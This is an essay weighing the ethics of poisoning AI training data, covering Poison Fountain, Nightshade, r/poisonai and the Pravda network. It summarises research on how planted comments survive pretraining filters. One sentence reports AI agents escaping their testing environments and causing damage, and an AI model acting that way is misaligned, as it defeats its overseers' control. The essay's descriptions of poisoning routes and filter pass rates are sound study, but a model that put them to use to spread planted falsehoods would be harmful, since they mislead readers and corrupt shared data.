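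Site owners range from a hobbyist who pays her own bandwidth bill to a publisher with a legal department. Both can openly refuse AI crawlers and are weak only in that they can't make a crawler obey. The publisher has a fair chance of fixing that in court. Scott similarly contrasts the middle and upper classes in liberal democracies, who have campaigns, lobbying and lawyers, with peasants, whose only resort short of rebellion for much of history was everyday resistance.

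Well-paid engineers fit Scott's definition worst. If Poison Fountain's members do work for major American AI companies, as one of them has said, they are among the people with the most other options. Vincent and colleagues expected this difficulty, writing that the people best placed to poison data are machine-learning researchers and other technologists, "an already relatively privileged group", although they could use their skills on behalf of people who lack them. An engineer may be weak towards her employer, who can dismiss her for speaking out. But Scott's definition concerns claims that a superior class makes on the resisters themselves, such as rent, taxes or deference. An engineer who wants to stop a dangerous technology may have a serious reason to act, but that reason doesn't depend on her being weak.

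Her method also differs from that of the tithe evaders, who hoped that nobody would notice. Poison Fountain has a public message but anonymous members. It resembles the Captain Swing disturbances of the 1830s, which Scott uses to illustrate this combination. English farm labourers came at night, in disguise, and demanded the destruction of threshing machines. Unlike Poison Fountain, though, they attacked the machines directly and did not spoil the food supply.

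*Data Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Agnew, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that makes it harder for language models to extract personal details from a text, and argues that resistance is justified where there is a clear imbalance of power and the resister means to protect herself from harm. Where law is weak, the paper argues, people's ability to resist helps determine how badly the powerful can behave. Employers who pay too little, for example, can expect strikes and theft. The woman in case A, who sends decoy searches, meets both conditions, and so does the artist in case B, who cloaks her own pictures. The campaigner in case D, who posts falsehoods where people read and models train, meets the first condition but probably not the second, since false statements about medicines don't protect her from anything. The paper concedes that people with reprehensible views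 can use the same tactics.

Another objection to poisoning is that many people may not be able to do it. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, focus on marginalised people and judge a method partly by whether those people can use it. They note that anyone can withhold data, while poisoning may take technical knowledge. If mostly engineers can poison data, then poisoning isn't obviously a weapon of the weak.

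### Data poisoning as civil disobedience

In April 2026 three academics at Monash University argued in The Conversation that data poisoning may be a form of ethical civil disobedience. They say poisoning AI companies' data may be justified, even if it is illegal, if the companies operate with the state's approval in ways that affect people's rights to privacy, copyright, safe work or education. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices of a constitutional system", but they don't test poisoning against the conditions he set for civil disobedience.

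In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. The protester acts openly, gives fair notice and accepts the legal consequences, which shows that she respects the legal system as a whole even though she breaks part of it. She appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Rawls thought such acts were justified mainly against serious and clear injustice, after ordinary political appeals had failed. He had in mind a nearly just society, where such an appeal has some chance of success.

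Covert pollution can meet the requirement of conscience, because a campaigner may sincerely believe that she is opposing an injustice. Rawls insisted on non-violence because injuring other people obscures the appeal to their sense of justice, and although covert pollution involves no physical attack, a false drug dose in the data could injure someone.

Poisoning plainly fails civil disobedience's requirement of publicity. If a poisoned page works as intended, the filters pass it as ordinary text, the model learns from it, and nobody knows that a protest has taken place. A campaigner who hides her identity also avoids any legal consequences, though it is uncertain whether there are any. The Monash academics mention possible penalties under American and British computer-misuse laws, and Vincent and colleagues regard the legality of poisoning as an open question. If poisoning is lawful, the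 campaigner hasn't disobeyed any law, which removes one objection to her protest, but she also can't claim the standing that people earn by openly breaking a law and facing the penalty.

The site owner in case C, who serves junk only to crawlers that ignore her refusal, could come much closer to Rawls's account of civil disobedience by posting a notice under her own name that says she does this. She wouldn't have marked each junk page, but developers would know about the practice, whom to contact and how to avoid it. The campaigner in case D can't be this open, because her protest works only while the falsehood stays hidden. If she labels her false drug dose as false, developers can remove it and readers will ignore it.

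The article's historical comparisons support different conclusions. One is with Rosa Parks, who refused to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama, and the 13-month boycott that followed. Parks acted in public, and the police arrested her. Tens of thousands of Black residents then stopped riding the buses, for reasons everyone in the city knew. They withheld their own custom and did not mislead other passengers. The digital counterpart of a boycott is to stop supplying data, which most people would find much easier to defend than poisoning it.

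The other comparison is with workplace sabotage, such as farm workers who broke machinery and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. This is closer to poisoning because it is covert and damages a product, but for the same reason it isn't civil disobedience as Rawls understood it. Breaking a machine costs the farmer money, while salting the sugar affects the hotel's guests. A guest will notice the salt at the first sip, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. The Monash academics acknowledge that people trust AI too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. This is a bigger concession than they make it seem, since the harms they want to prevent include social harms to the people who use these systems.

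### The case for uncivil disobedience

A defender of covert pollution could reply that Rawls asks too much. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that people may sometimes disobey in "uncivil" ways, by acting secretly, evading punishment, giving offence or even using force. Members of the Underground Railroad secretly broke the law to help slaves escape in the United States. If they had announced their plans and waited for the police, they would have betrayed the fugitives. Delmas argues that the principles philosophers use to explain why we should obey the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also oblige us to resist serious injustice, and that civil methods aren't always enough.

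This means that secrecy is not a general objection to pollution, so someone can cloak her pictures without announcing it. But Delmas still requires the injustice to be serious. Resisters must also respect other people's interests, above all in their lives and bodily safety, and take care over how much harm their methods do. People can dispute how serious an injustice it is to train a model on someone's pictures without asking. Someone who thinks it a real but moderate wrong can't claim all the freedom that Delmas gives to people who opposed slavery.

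Secrecy on the Underground Railroad also protected the fugitive, and the rescuers risked prison themselves. In case D, secrecy keeps readers from learning that a page is false, the one thing they would need to know to protect themselves, and they bear much of the risk. Delmas's argument can therefore excuse an artist's or a site owner's secrecy far more easily than the campaigner's.

### Data as a bargaining chip

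The labourers of Sedaka lost much of their bargaining power when the farmers stopped needing them. By contrast, Vincent and colleagues argue that the public has power over technology companies because search engines, recommendation systems and many other products depend on data the public produces. They call this power data leverage, and say that a group exerts it by harming a company's technology or helping a competitor's, or by threatening to do either. They list three "data levers".

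In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. They may leave a service altogether or keep using it while holding something back, like an Amazon customer who keeps shopping but stops writing reviews. Deletion works only if the company also gives up what its models have already learned from the data. The US Federal Trade Commission required this in 2021, when it made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

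Data poisoning, the second lever, means supplying data that makes the system worse. It can be as simple as leaving a pop playlist running in an empty room so that a music service recommends pop to other people who dislike it. The third, which Vincent and colleagues call conscious data contribution, means giving data to a competitor. Someone might switch to another search engine, or copy photos from one platform to a rival.

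Vincent and colleagues rate poisoning as the hardest of the three tactics to take part in and the most troubling legally and ethically, because it is inherently deceptive. If the company detects the false data and deletes it, the poisoners have in effect only gone on strike. A company with billions of users may not notice a strike by a few thousand, because each extra record improves a large system only slightly. A modest group can make more difference by giving its data to a small competitor. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of a system's users could bring a rival to around 80% of its best possible performance. Later research on algorithmic collective action has studied mathematically how large such groups must be.

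MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) gives a possible example of the first and third levers working together. In January 2021, millions of people deleted their WhatsApp accounts and moved to Signal or Telegram after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. Facebook then delayed the change. The users had made their objection clear without falsifying any data.

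Strikes and poisoning also differ in whom they hurt. Vincent and colleagues observe that when people withhold data from a recommendation system, the strikers themselves nearly always feel the effect most, because the system has less data about what they like. Similarly, a worker on strike loses her own wages first. This gives strikers a reason to stop when the dispute is no longer worth it. A poisoner whose false data spoils other people's results doesn't have that reason to stop.

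### What artists who refuse AI say

Most of this theory comes from academics, but for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed some of the people concerned. They spoke to 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, a few months after the release of Nightshade. The artists' work included fan fiction, ceramics, game design and crochet, and only one lived mainly from her art. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. The researchers had invited people with both positive and negative attitudes, but they don't claim that the group represents queer artists in general.

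These artists mostly describe a data strike, or a refusal to use the products. One now shows work only in person because companies may not respect an online opt-out. Another said she deliberately avoids generative AI because developers had trained the models on other people's work without consent. A third had seen fan-fiction writers ask at the top of their stories that no one scrape them, but doubted that this would stop anyone.

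Like the villagers in Sedaka, who cheated the tithe collector but still gave rice to their poor relatives, several of these artists regularly give their work away. One makes art as gifts because it brings people happiness, and another gives pottery to friends as a sign of love. They object to how companies take their work. One compared it to tracing, which means copying another artist's drawing without permission and is taboo in fan art. The same artist contrasted this with using drawings that artists publish as templates. Consent would therefore remove much of the grievance, but not all of it. Another artist said that asking permission would make the technology "a lot more ethical" but worried that people might still use the models to make derogatory pictures.

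Even these milder forms of resistance can hurt people on the same side. Some artists in online communities accuse others of secretly using AI, sometimes falsely. One participant has friends who now film themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. This harm counts against the practice under Scott's footnote, because it falls on other artists and not on the companies.

Taylor and colleagues quote only one of the 15 on poisoning tools. He told them that most people used the tools to "mess with the datasets" so that developers couldn't use their models any more, but he liked them because he was looking forward to the strange pictures that damaged models might produce. An artist may enjoy the result of poisoning without wanting anything from the company, so it is hard to describe every use of these tools as bargaining.

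### Demands and damage

Vincent and colleagues suggest that a group could poison some of its data and "make some demand in return for the 'antidote'". Ali Alkhatib, a researcher who was not involved in their work, told MIT Technology Review that people could "mess with the well and make demands with that threat". A group that makes a demand is in a better moral position than one that only wants to do damage, partly because the company can end the harm by agreeing. Outsiders can also weigh the demand against the harm, and may decide that fair payment for illustrators justifies some disruption but not a great deal. The group also needs a spokesperson, so others can argue with that person and later check whether the group has kept its word.

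None of that makes the threat itself legitimate, since a kidnapper can also make a demand and keep his promise once he is paid. A striking worker threatens to withhold labour that she is free to withhold anyway, whereas someone who threatens to spread false medical advice unless a company pays writers is threatening something she would ordinarily have no right to do. A demand therefore adds most to a case that is already fairly strong. An artist who cloaks her own pictures strengthens her position by saying she will post clean ones once developers ask permission, but making a demand doesn't turn the campaigner's wrong against readers in case D into fair bargaining.

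The group must also be able to keep its promise to stop. Shoppers who feed false ratings to a website can later give the company a list of their accounts, and the company can delete the ratings. A campaigner who has posted false pages on the open web can publish a list of them, which would help developers preparing their next model. But she can't recall the copies in public archives or undo what a finished model has already learned from them, so her "antidote" would work slowly and only in part, however sincere she was.

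Bargaining also depends on whether each side trusts the other to keep its word. The artist who shows work only in person wouldn't trust a company's opt-out even if one were offered, and a company has little reason to trust an anonymous group that promises to stop poisoning. Unions partly solve this problem because they have members, officers and contracts that both sides can enforce, all of which a loose crowd of internet users lacks. Alkhatib doubted whether people who spend five seconds on a search engine would ever see themselves as a lasting community.

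Poison Fountain's makers avoid the problem by not bargaining. Their declared aim is damage, so a company could satisfy them only by giving up the product. Someone with that aim can't defend the damage by saying it will end once writers or artists get better terms, and has to show instead that the systems do so much wrong, or are so dangerous, that damaging them is justified in itself.

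## Pollution as defence against a wrong or a danger

Someone who damages AI models and demands nothing in return may still claim to be defending herself or others. An artist can argue that she may resist because developers wronged her by training models on her pictures without asking. A campaigner can argue that AI endangers people's lives and that damaging it protects them. Both arguments rely on the widely accepted principle that people may harm an attacker if they have to, but the campaigner's would justify far more harm than the artist's.

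### Is training on someone's work theft?

Many artists call AI image generation theft. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) concludes that their central complaint is about stolen labour, because other kinds of theft fit less well. An open letter called the collection of training images "the greatest art heist in history", but nobody lost a painting. Plagiarism is closer, because image generators occasionally reproduce a picture from their training data and users often ask for the style of a named artist, but many uses do neither. One digital artist illustrated the complaint about labour by comparing developers to people who send robots into a farmer's field to harvest the wheat without consent and deliver it to bakers, who may make good bread but couldn't make any without the wheat.

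Goetze bases the argument on the philosopher John Locke's view that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and that they come to own what they make by working on things they are entitled to use. A painter works with ideas and techniques that belong to nobody, so the picture is hers. A developer who trains a model on it is like someone who bakes a cake with stolen grain, whose real work in baking gives them no right to the grain. On this account, owners also have a right to protect their labour and its products from theft, and a defence of pollution can start from that right. Goetze lists software that confuses or damages training among the artists' protest tactics, but the paper is about whether training is wrong, not how much damage artists may do in response.

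The main reply is that the artist, unlike the farmer who lost her grain, still has her picture. Human artists also routinely learn from one another's work without asking, so if training a model on public pictures is theft, every art student seems to be a thief too. Goetze links this reply with the legal scholars Jessica Litman and Lawrence Lessig, who criticise copyright law for obstructing the sharing and reuse of creative work online.

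Goetze answers that theft is wrong because it uses something that belongs to another person without her consent, even if she is left with no less than before, as when somebody secretly copies her notes. Artists usually learn from one another's pictures without asking permission, because they share an understanding that people who see a picture may learn from it. No such understanding covered the collection of billions of pictures to build image generators. Scale matters too, because a human artist studies a limited number of works and paints slowly, whereas an image generator draws on its whole training set and can produce enough pictures to crowd out the artists whose work it was trained on. Goetze thinks royalties wouldn't solve this, because artists would still lose opportunities to earn a living.

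The argument from consent is stronger than the argument from scale. Photography also took a great deal of work from painters, as Goetze mentions, and losing customers to a cheaper rival isn't robbery. The argument from consent has a gap too. If a use of pictures is so new that no norm covers it, the lack of artists' agreement doesn't show that developers had to ask. But an artist who has said no, in words or in a machine-readable file, has a clear complaint against a developer who takes her work anyway, whether or not that counts as theft.

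### Poison Fountain's reasons

Poison Fountain's makers say they want to "inflict damage" on AI systems because they see AI as a danger to humanity. Landymore quotes the project's website as agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". The makers don't mainly complain that anyone has taken their work. An anonymous member told *The Register* that "what's left is weapons", since nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world.

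Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, has warned about AI for years. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5* quotes him as saying it is conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton was more recently alarmed by AI agents that had escaped their testing environments and caused real damage, and that he expects smarter systems to be harder to control. Poison Fountain's makers are therefore not inventing the danger. But Hinton's authority supports only the warnings, and someone can accept them all and still doubt that bad training data would make anybody safer.

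### What counts as defence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a man who is trying to kill someone out of jealousy. The victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him, and doesn't wrong him by doing so. The attacker can't complain, claim compensation or fight back, because he has no right against this harm in the circumstances. Philosophers say he is liable to it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one needs a different justification, because the one person has done nothing to lose his rights. Harming him can be justified only as the lesser evil, which requires the good to be much greater than the harm.

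Some philosophers think a person is liable only if they are to blame for an unjust threat, while others think being responsible for it is enough. The standard example for the second view is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. She did nothing blameworthy, but she chose to do something she knew was risky. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls such people "minimally responsible". An AI developer with good evidence that its system is safe could be in a similar position if that evidence turns out to be misleading.

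People who are liable to defensive harm are liable to only a limited amount of it. Nobody may use a flamethrower to stop a slap, even if there is no other way to stop it. Philosophers call this limit narrow proportionality. If the victim's defence will also injure a passer-by, those injuries must meet a much stricter limit, called wide proportionality, because the passer-by isn't liable to any harm.

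Defensive harm must also be necessary, which people usually take to mean that no less harmful method would work as well. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, thinks this is too simple. He imagines a woman who can either kill two murderous attackers, which gives her a 99% chance of survival, or spare them and survive for certain by killing a bystander. She must kill the attackers and accept the slightly worse odds. McMahan concludes that necessity requires the best trade-off between the harm prevented and the harm caused, with harm to innocent people weighing more heavily. So a campaigner may have to choose a less effective kind of pollution if it spares the public.

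The last condition is a reasonable chance of success. McMahan argues that nobody can be liable to harm that would protect no one, because liability is about who should bear harm when someone has to. This separates defence from punishment. Other philosophers have tried to justify hopeless resistance. They say a man who shoots at the gang surrounding him, although he is sure to die, may be defending his honour or protesting against the wrong. That might excuse an artist whose cloaking turns out not to work, but it can hardly excuse hurting bystanders to make a gesture.

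### Defending one's own work

The artist in case B, who cloaks her own pictures, can meet these conditions fairly easily. With a tool like Glaze, she affects only developers who take the pictures. If they ignored her refusal, they are liable to some harm on almost any theory. If they reasonably thought they were free to take the pictures, they would not be liable on theories that require blame, but she has the simpler justification that the pictures are hers and she doesn't owe anyone a clean copy to train on.

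How much harm an artist may do in defence depends on what she stands to lose, which is control over her work and perhaps some commissions. Banks sometimes pack their cash with dye that ruins the notes if they are stolen but leaves the robber's other money alone. Altering her pictures so that a model learns nothing useful from them is similarly proportionate. It would be disproportionate to ruin an entire image generator because its developer took one of her pictures among billions.

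Artists might reply that developers took from all of them, so together they may do more. Each artist may protect her own pictures, and if enough of them do, a developer's whole collection may become hard to use. That seems acceptable as long as the developer can avoid the damage by leaving out the work of everyone who objects. It is less acceptable if a few altered pictures also spoil what the model has learned from willing contributors or public-domain works, as Nightshade may do. Nightshade's damage also reaches users who took nothing from the artists, so the harm to them must meet the test of wide proportionality.

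So she should use Glaze if it protects her style about as well as Nightshade, and she needs neither if a simple refusal keeps developers away. Defence must also be against something she can still prevent. Altering the pictures she posts today doesn't remove older ones from a finished model, and if she does it only to make the company suffer, she is punishing it rather than defending herself. The same reasoning supports the site owner in case C, who serves junk only to crawlers that ignore her refusal, provided the junk is merely worthless and wouldn't mislead anyone if it slipped through.

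The labour-theft argument doesn't cover case D, in which a campaigner posts false facts or faulty code where people read them and models train on them. The wrong in that argument is the use of an artist's work without permission, and faulty code in a public library doesn't stop anyone from using her pictures. At most, the argument justifies spoiling what developers get from her own work.

### Defending people from AI

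If AI threatens the human species, much greater harm would be proportionate. It wouldn't matter who owned the training data or whether they had agreed to its use. A campaigner could justify damaging every powerful model, and she would have no obvious reason to limit herself to polluting data. Landymore introduces Poison Fountain as an option for people who find blowing up data centres too extreme. But proportionality alone can't explain why somebody who expects human extinction should choose the milder one.

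Philosophers have met this problem before in the debate about eco-sabotage (sabotage to protect animals or the environment). Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, defends some of it by comparing it to destroying an attacker's weapon. Manson also criticises Kemmerer's earlier argument, based on the ethics of war, that most US citizens were legitimate targets because of how they treat animals. To prevent such conclusions, Manson requires saboteurs in a democracy to appeal to a value that nobody may reject, such as the right to life, rather than to a private moral view.

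Poison Fountain passes that test, since hardly anyone denies that human survival matters. The disagreement is about facts, and very high stakes can make weak evidence look sufficient. Suppose poisoning lowered the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in a million. On average that would save 8,000 lives, which might outweigh a great many wrong chatbot answers. But if poisoning were just as likely to raise the danger by the same amount, the expected benefit would be zero, and the people who got the wrong answers would have suffered for nothing. The campaigner therefore needs good evidence that poisoning makes people safer on balance, not just evidence that AI is dangerous.

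Eco-saboteurs can often show clearer results. Manson describes how the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd damaged whaling ships, and Japan's whalers admitted that this cut their catch by hundreds of whales a year. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who attacked the Dakota Access oil pipeline, reportedly caused about $6 million of damage and delayed the oil for two months. Even so, it is hard to show that the two women protected anyone from climate change, and Manson suggests that single acts may have to count as parts of a longer strategy. Battistoni (2022), in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, doubted that sabotage would achieve what years of campaigning had not, and called the hope that it would "oddly comforting".

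Poison Fountain can protect people only if its text gets through the filters, which can be measured, and then makes models worse in a way that reduces the danger. Developers must also respond by slowing down, though they could instead buy cleaner data or go back to older archives. If the plan has no real chance of working, then on McMahan's view even a reckless developer isn't liable to the damage.

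The project's claim that no other options remain also weakens its case for poisoning. If AI has spread too far for regulation to stop it, poisoned web pages probably won't stop it either, because they can't affect models people have already downloaded or crawls archived before the poisoning.

Poisoners also have less control than saboteurs over whom they hit. Farsight's *The Ethics of Ecological Sabotage* observes that an object can't be liable to harm, so a saboteur has to show that its owner is liable. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, thinks this can be shown for oil companies that culpably contribute to climate change, and holds that sabotage against them has a justification so far as it is effective and proportionate. A saboteur can choose a particular company's pipeline, but a poisoned page goes to any crawler that fetches it. It may also reach a university group that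 uses a public archive to build a small translation model that threatens nobody.

Arridge also discusses an argument by the philosophers Lai and Lim that sabotage can be fairer than blocking a road, because the burden falls on the owners most responsible for the damage rather than on the public. Poisoned data is more like a roadblock because it also burdens the public, but the people affected can't see it as drivers can see a roadblock.

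### Damaged models and their users

Nobody can use a destroyed weapon, and Arridge similarly counts property as destroyed only when it can no longer do its job, like a pipeline that can't carry oil. But a poisoned model usually still works, and its owner may release it without noticing anything wrong. In 2017, according to The Economist's *Digital poisons*, researchers showed how poisoned data could make a self-driving car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a security researcher needed about an hour and less than $100 to poison a model of the kind anyone can download and run, and warns that such tampering can escape detection. If the fear is that people will lose control of AI, a model with hidden faults may be more dangerous than a sound one.

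A defender of poisoning could reply that the faults needn't stay hidden. If tests show that an expensive training run has gone badly, the company loses time and money, and no customer uses the model. Or customers may notice the faults and leave. TechRadar describes this hope, that models will become "too frustrating to trust". This is the best argument for damaging models, but a campaigner can't ensure that outcome. Developers are most likely to find and repair the obvious faults, which are the ones that would slow them down, while the faults that tests miss reach the public.

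Even if the company is liable, most of its users aren't. A campaigner might answer that users share responsibility for the danger because they help pay for it, and a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to support her. A man holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers, hoping for a $20 reward, each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference, but it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. But the helpers presumably know what the water is for. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't think she is helping to endanger humanity, and a patient whose doctor consults one may have contributed nothing.

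Harm to users therefore has to be the lesser evil, and many of them would refuse this kind of protection if asked. Some philosophers think a rescuer may not count the benefit to people who validly refuse to be rescued. Suppose a father is beating his five adult children, and four of them refuse help. A rescuer may still use force against him for the sake of the fifth. But if the rescue would kill a bystander, and only the good of saving all five could justify that, the four refusals rule it out. Poisoning harms bystanders too, so it matters how many people would rather keep a working model. Someone who fears extinction can reply that the lives of everyone else, including children too young to decide, are still reason enough, and she would be right if poisoning reduced the danger.

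### Acting alone

A campaigner may weigh all this honestly and still believe that poisoning would do more good than harm, even though other people with the same worries and skills have considered it and decided against it. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who acts is usually the one with the highest estimate of the benefits, and that estimate is the most likely to be too high. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

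Suppose that poisoning is in fact harmful, and that each person who considers it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. If 20 people decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. With 100 people it is over 99%. In practice people read the same articles and talk to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes and the real figures would be lower, but the risk would still rise with the number of people.

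Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this situation should be slower to act alone than their judgement suggests. They can talk to the others who could act, treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting, or leave the decision to a vote or an institution. Anonymous campaigners could do some of this, for instance by publishing their reasoning and inviting criticism before releasing anything.

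The unilateralist's curse is more serious when fewer people are needed to damage a model. If a handful can do it, the most alarmed handful decides for everyone. If it takes thousands of site owners, one person's mistake matters little and taking part is more like voting, except that opponents of poisoning can't vote against it.

Defenders of poisoning can also point out that AI companies act unilaterally. If a dozen companies each decide whether a new system is safe enough to release, the most optimistic one may go first and expose everybody to the risk. This is a good argument for rules that bind all the companies, but a much weaker one for poisoning, because the campaigner's estimate of the risk may be wrong for the same reason as the company's.

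An honest mistake doesn't necessarily excuse the campaigner, either. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a homeowner aims a shotgun at a stranded motorist because she mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. Her mistake is reasonable, but philosophers who base liability on responsibility think she is liable to defensive harm and he isn't, because he has done nothing wrong. A campaigner who is right about the danger of AI but wrong about the remedy would be in a similar position towards the people who rely on the models she damages.

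## The case against polluting shared data

People could object that the web isn't a campaigner's to spoil, even if she is right that AI is dangerous and that bad data would slow it down. Readers, historians, Wikipedia editors and small developers rely on the web, and most of them have no part in her quarrel with the AI companies. TechRadar warns that the movement to poison AI comes with "a huge risk of collateral damage".

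### Falsehoods written for machines

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed some users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai (Dellinger, 2026), a Reddit community whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI models will repeat them. The community began in January and has 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

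In the Reddit version, Trump caught rabies from a bite by Vice President JD Vance after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told him it would give him superpowers. A news site called WKNA 49 then reported this as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's answer cited that article and an unrelated ABC News report. The company fixed the result and said its tool had been "deliberately tricked."

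The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's AI retrieved the story from the web, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed and regurgitated" it, which implies training. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that this feature, Search Assist, scans the web and writes a short answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. The story gave 7 June as the date of death, and Dellinger was reporting the false answer by 25 June, too soon for a newly trained model. The episode is therefore no evidence that r/poisonai can change what a model learns.

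The joke post about Vance's death probably did little harm. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because "it is clearly satire", and anyone who read the original post would have seen that Vance had died "aged 205". But people who asked the search engine whether the president was dead got a plain statement with a date and a cause, without the jokes that marked it as satire. A false drug dose could reach people the same way, and it wouldn't look absurd in either the original post or the search engine's answer.

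Planted material also reaches people who aren't using AI. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to a network of pro-Kremlin websites among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts. An editor who cites such a page in good faith passes the claim on to readers who have no reason to doubt it. Common Crawl keeps its copies unchanged, so researchers who use the archive may still find a falsehood years after its author has taken it down.

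Polluting shared data also harms small developers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model meant to represent languages more equally. Its developers decided that Russian-language text needed special filtering because of the same network. They removed sites under EU sanctions and filtered other Russian pages by topic, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. Filtering by topic probably discards some honest writing as well. A large company can do this work more easily than a small one, so a campaigner who wants to weaken the biggest AI companies may do more damage to their smallest competitors.

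### A licence for everyone

The second objection is that permission to pollute shared data can't be limited to people with good causes. If a sincere grievance justifies planting false material, then everyone who has one may do it, and others can pretend to. Companies already plant pages that praise their own products so that chatbots will recommend them. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that r/poisonai's activity works much like this kind of marketing, and that what people call it depends on their point of view.

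The pro-Kremlin sites in Wikipedia's source lists belong to the Pravda network, which a French government agency exposed in February 2024. According to later investigations summarised in *TildeOpen LLM*, the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood language models' training data than to win human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming".

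It is less clear how far the network has succeeded. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories the network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of responses, rebutted them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest. These figures depend heavily on the questions asked. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news had barely covered, and both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian account of research by the think tank Demos, reports that five models supported claims by a sanctioned Russian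 organisation in about one in six of 3,000 answers.

The October test concerned retrieval. The models searched for an obscure subject and found mostly pages that propagandists had written about it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is more relevant to training. It found the network's pages in Common Crawl and signs that language models had ingested them. But developers discard most of what Common Crawl collects, so finding a page there doesn't show that any particular model learned from it.

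InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal papers from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. The papers describe plans for websites that look like Wikipedia and are meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A project for Germany called for about 200,000 pages. The agency's operators built at least three such sites, which the hosting company later blocked.

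Armed forces can use the argument as well. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly poison the data used to train its adversaries' military AI. Conti says this would bring "a decisive asymmetric advantage", although "asymmetric warfare" usually describes a weaker side fighting a stronger one. The proposal follows three principles from the law of war: attacking only military systems, avoiding excessive harm to civilians, and acting only for a concrete military advantage. These are close to the conditions that philosophers place on self-defence, and a resister could appeal to them too. Conti concedes that such operations might erode trust in AI worldwide and that rivals could do the same to the United States, which is especially exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and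 foreign data.

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target*, published by Lawfare, that the spread of AI analysis "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy", with possibly profound consequences for civilian data. They say the US military has used the AI system Maven for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's commercial model Claude, and that corrupt data in such systems can endanger civilians as well as soldiers. Bad data meant for a chatbot could therefore affect a military system.

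An angry illustrator is not the moral equal of a sanctioned propaganda agency, but other people can't tell them apart. A moderator who finds a false statement about a medicine on a health forum sees only the statement. The person who posted it may be a writer with a real grievance, a rival drug company or a foreign intelligence service, and both the company and the intelligence service would gain by posing as the writer.

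### Comments on other people's websites

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) gives some idea of who could best use such a licence. It examines whether strangers could get text into training data by posting comments on websites they don't own. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, modelled their imaginary attacker on propaganda campaigns. They replaced the existing comments on archived Common Crawl pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters that the developers of *Olmo 3* had published.

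The HALFLIFE measure estimates the chance that an attempt to add text to a randomly chosen web page will put that text in a training set, by multiplying the chances of getting through three stages. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When software reduced those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there. The filters then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. The overall chance is therefore about 0.13%, or one page in 750.

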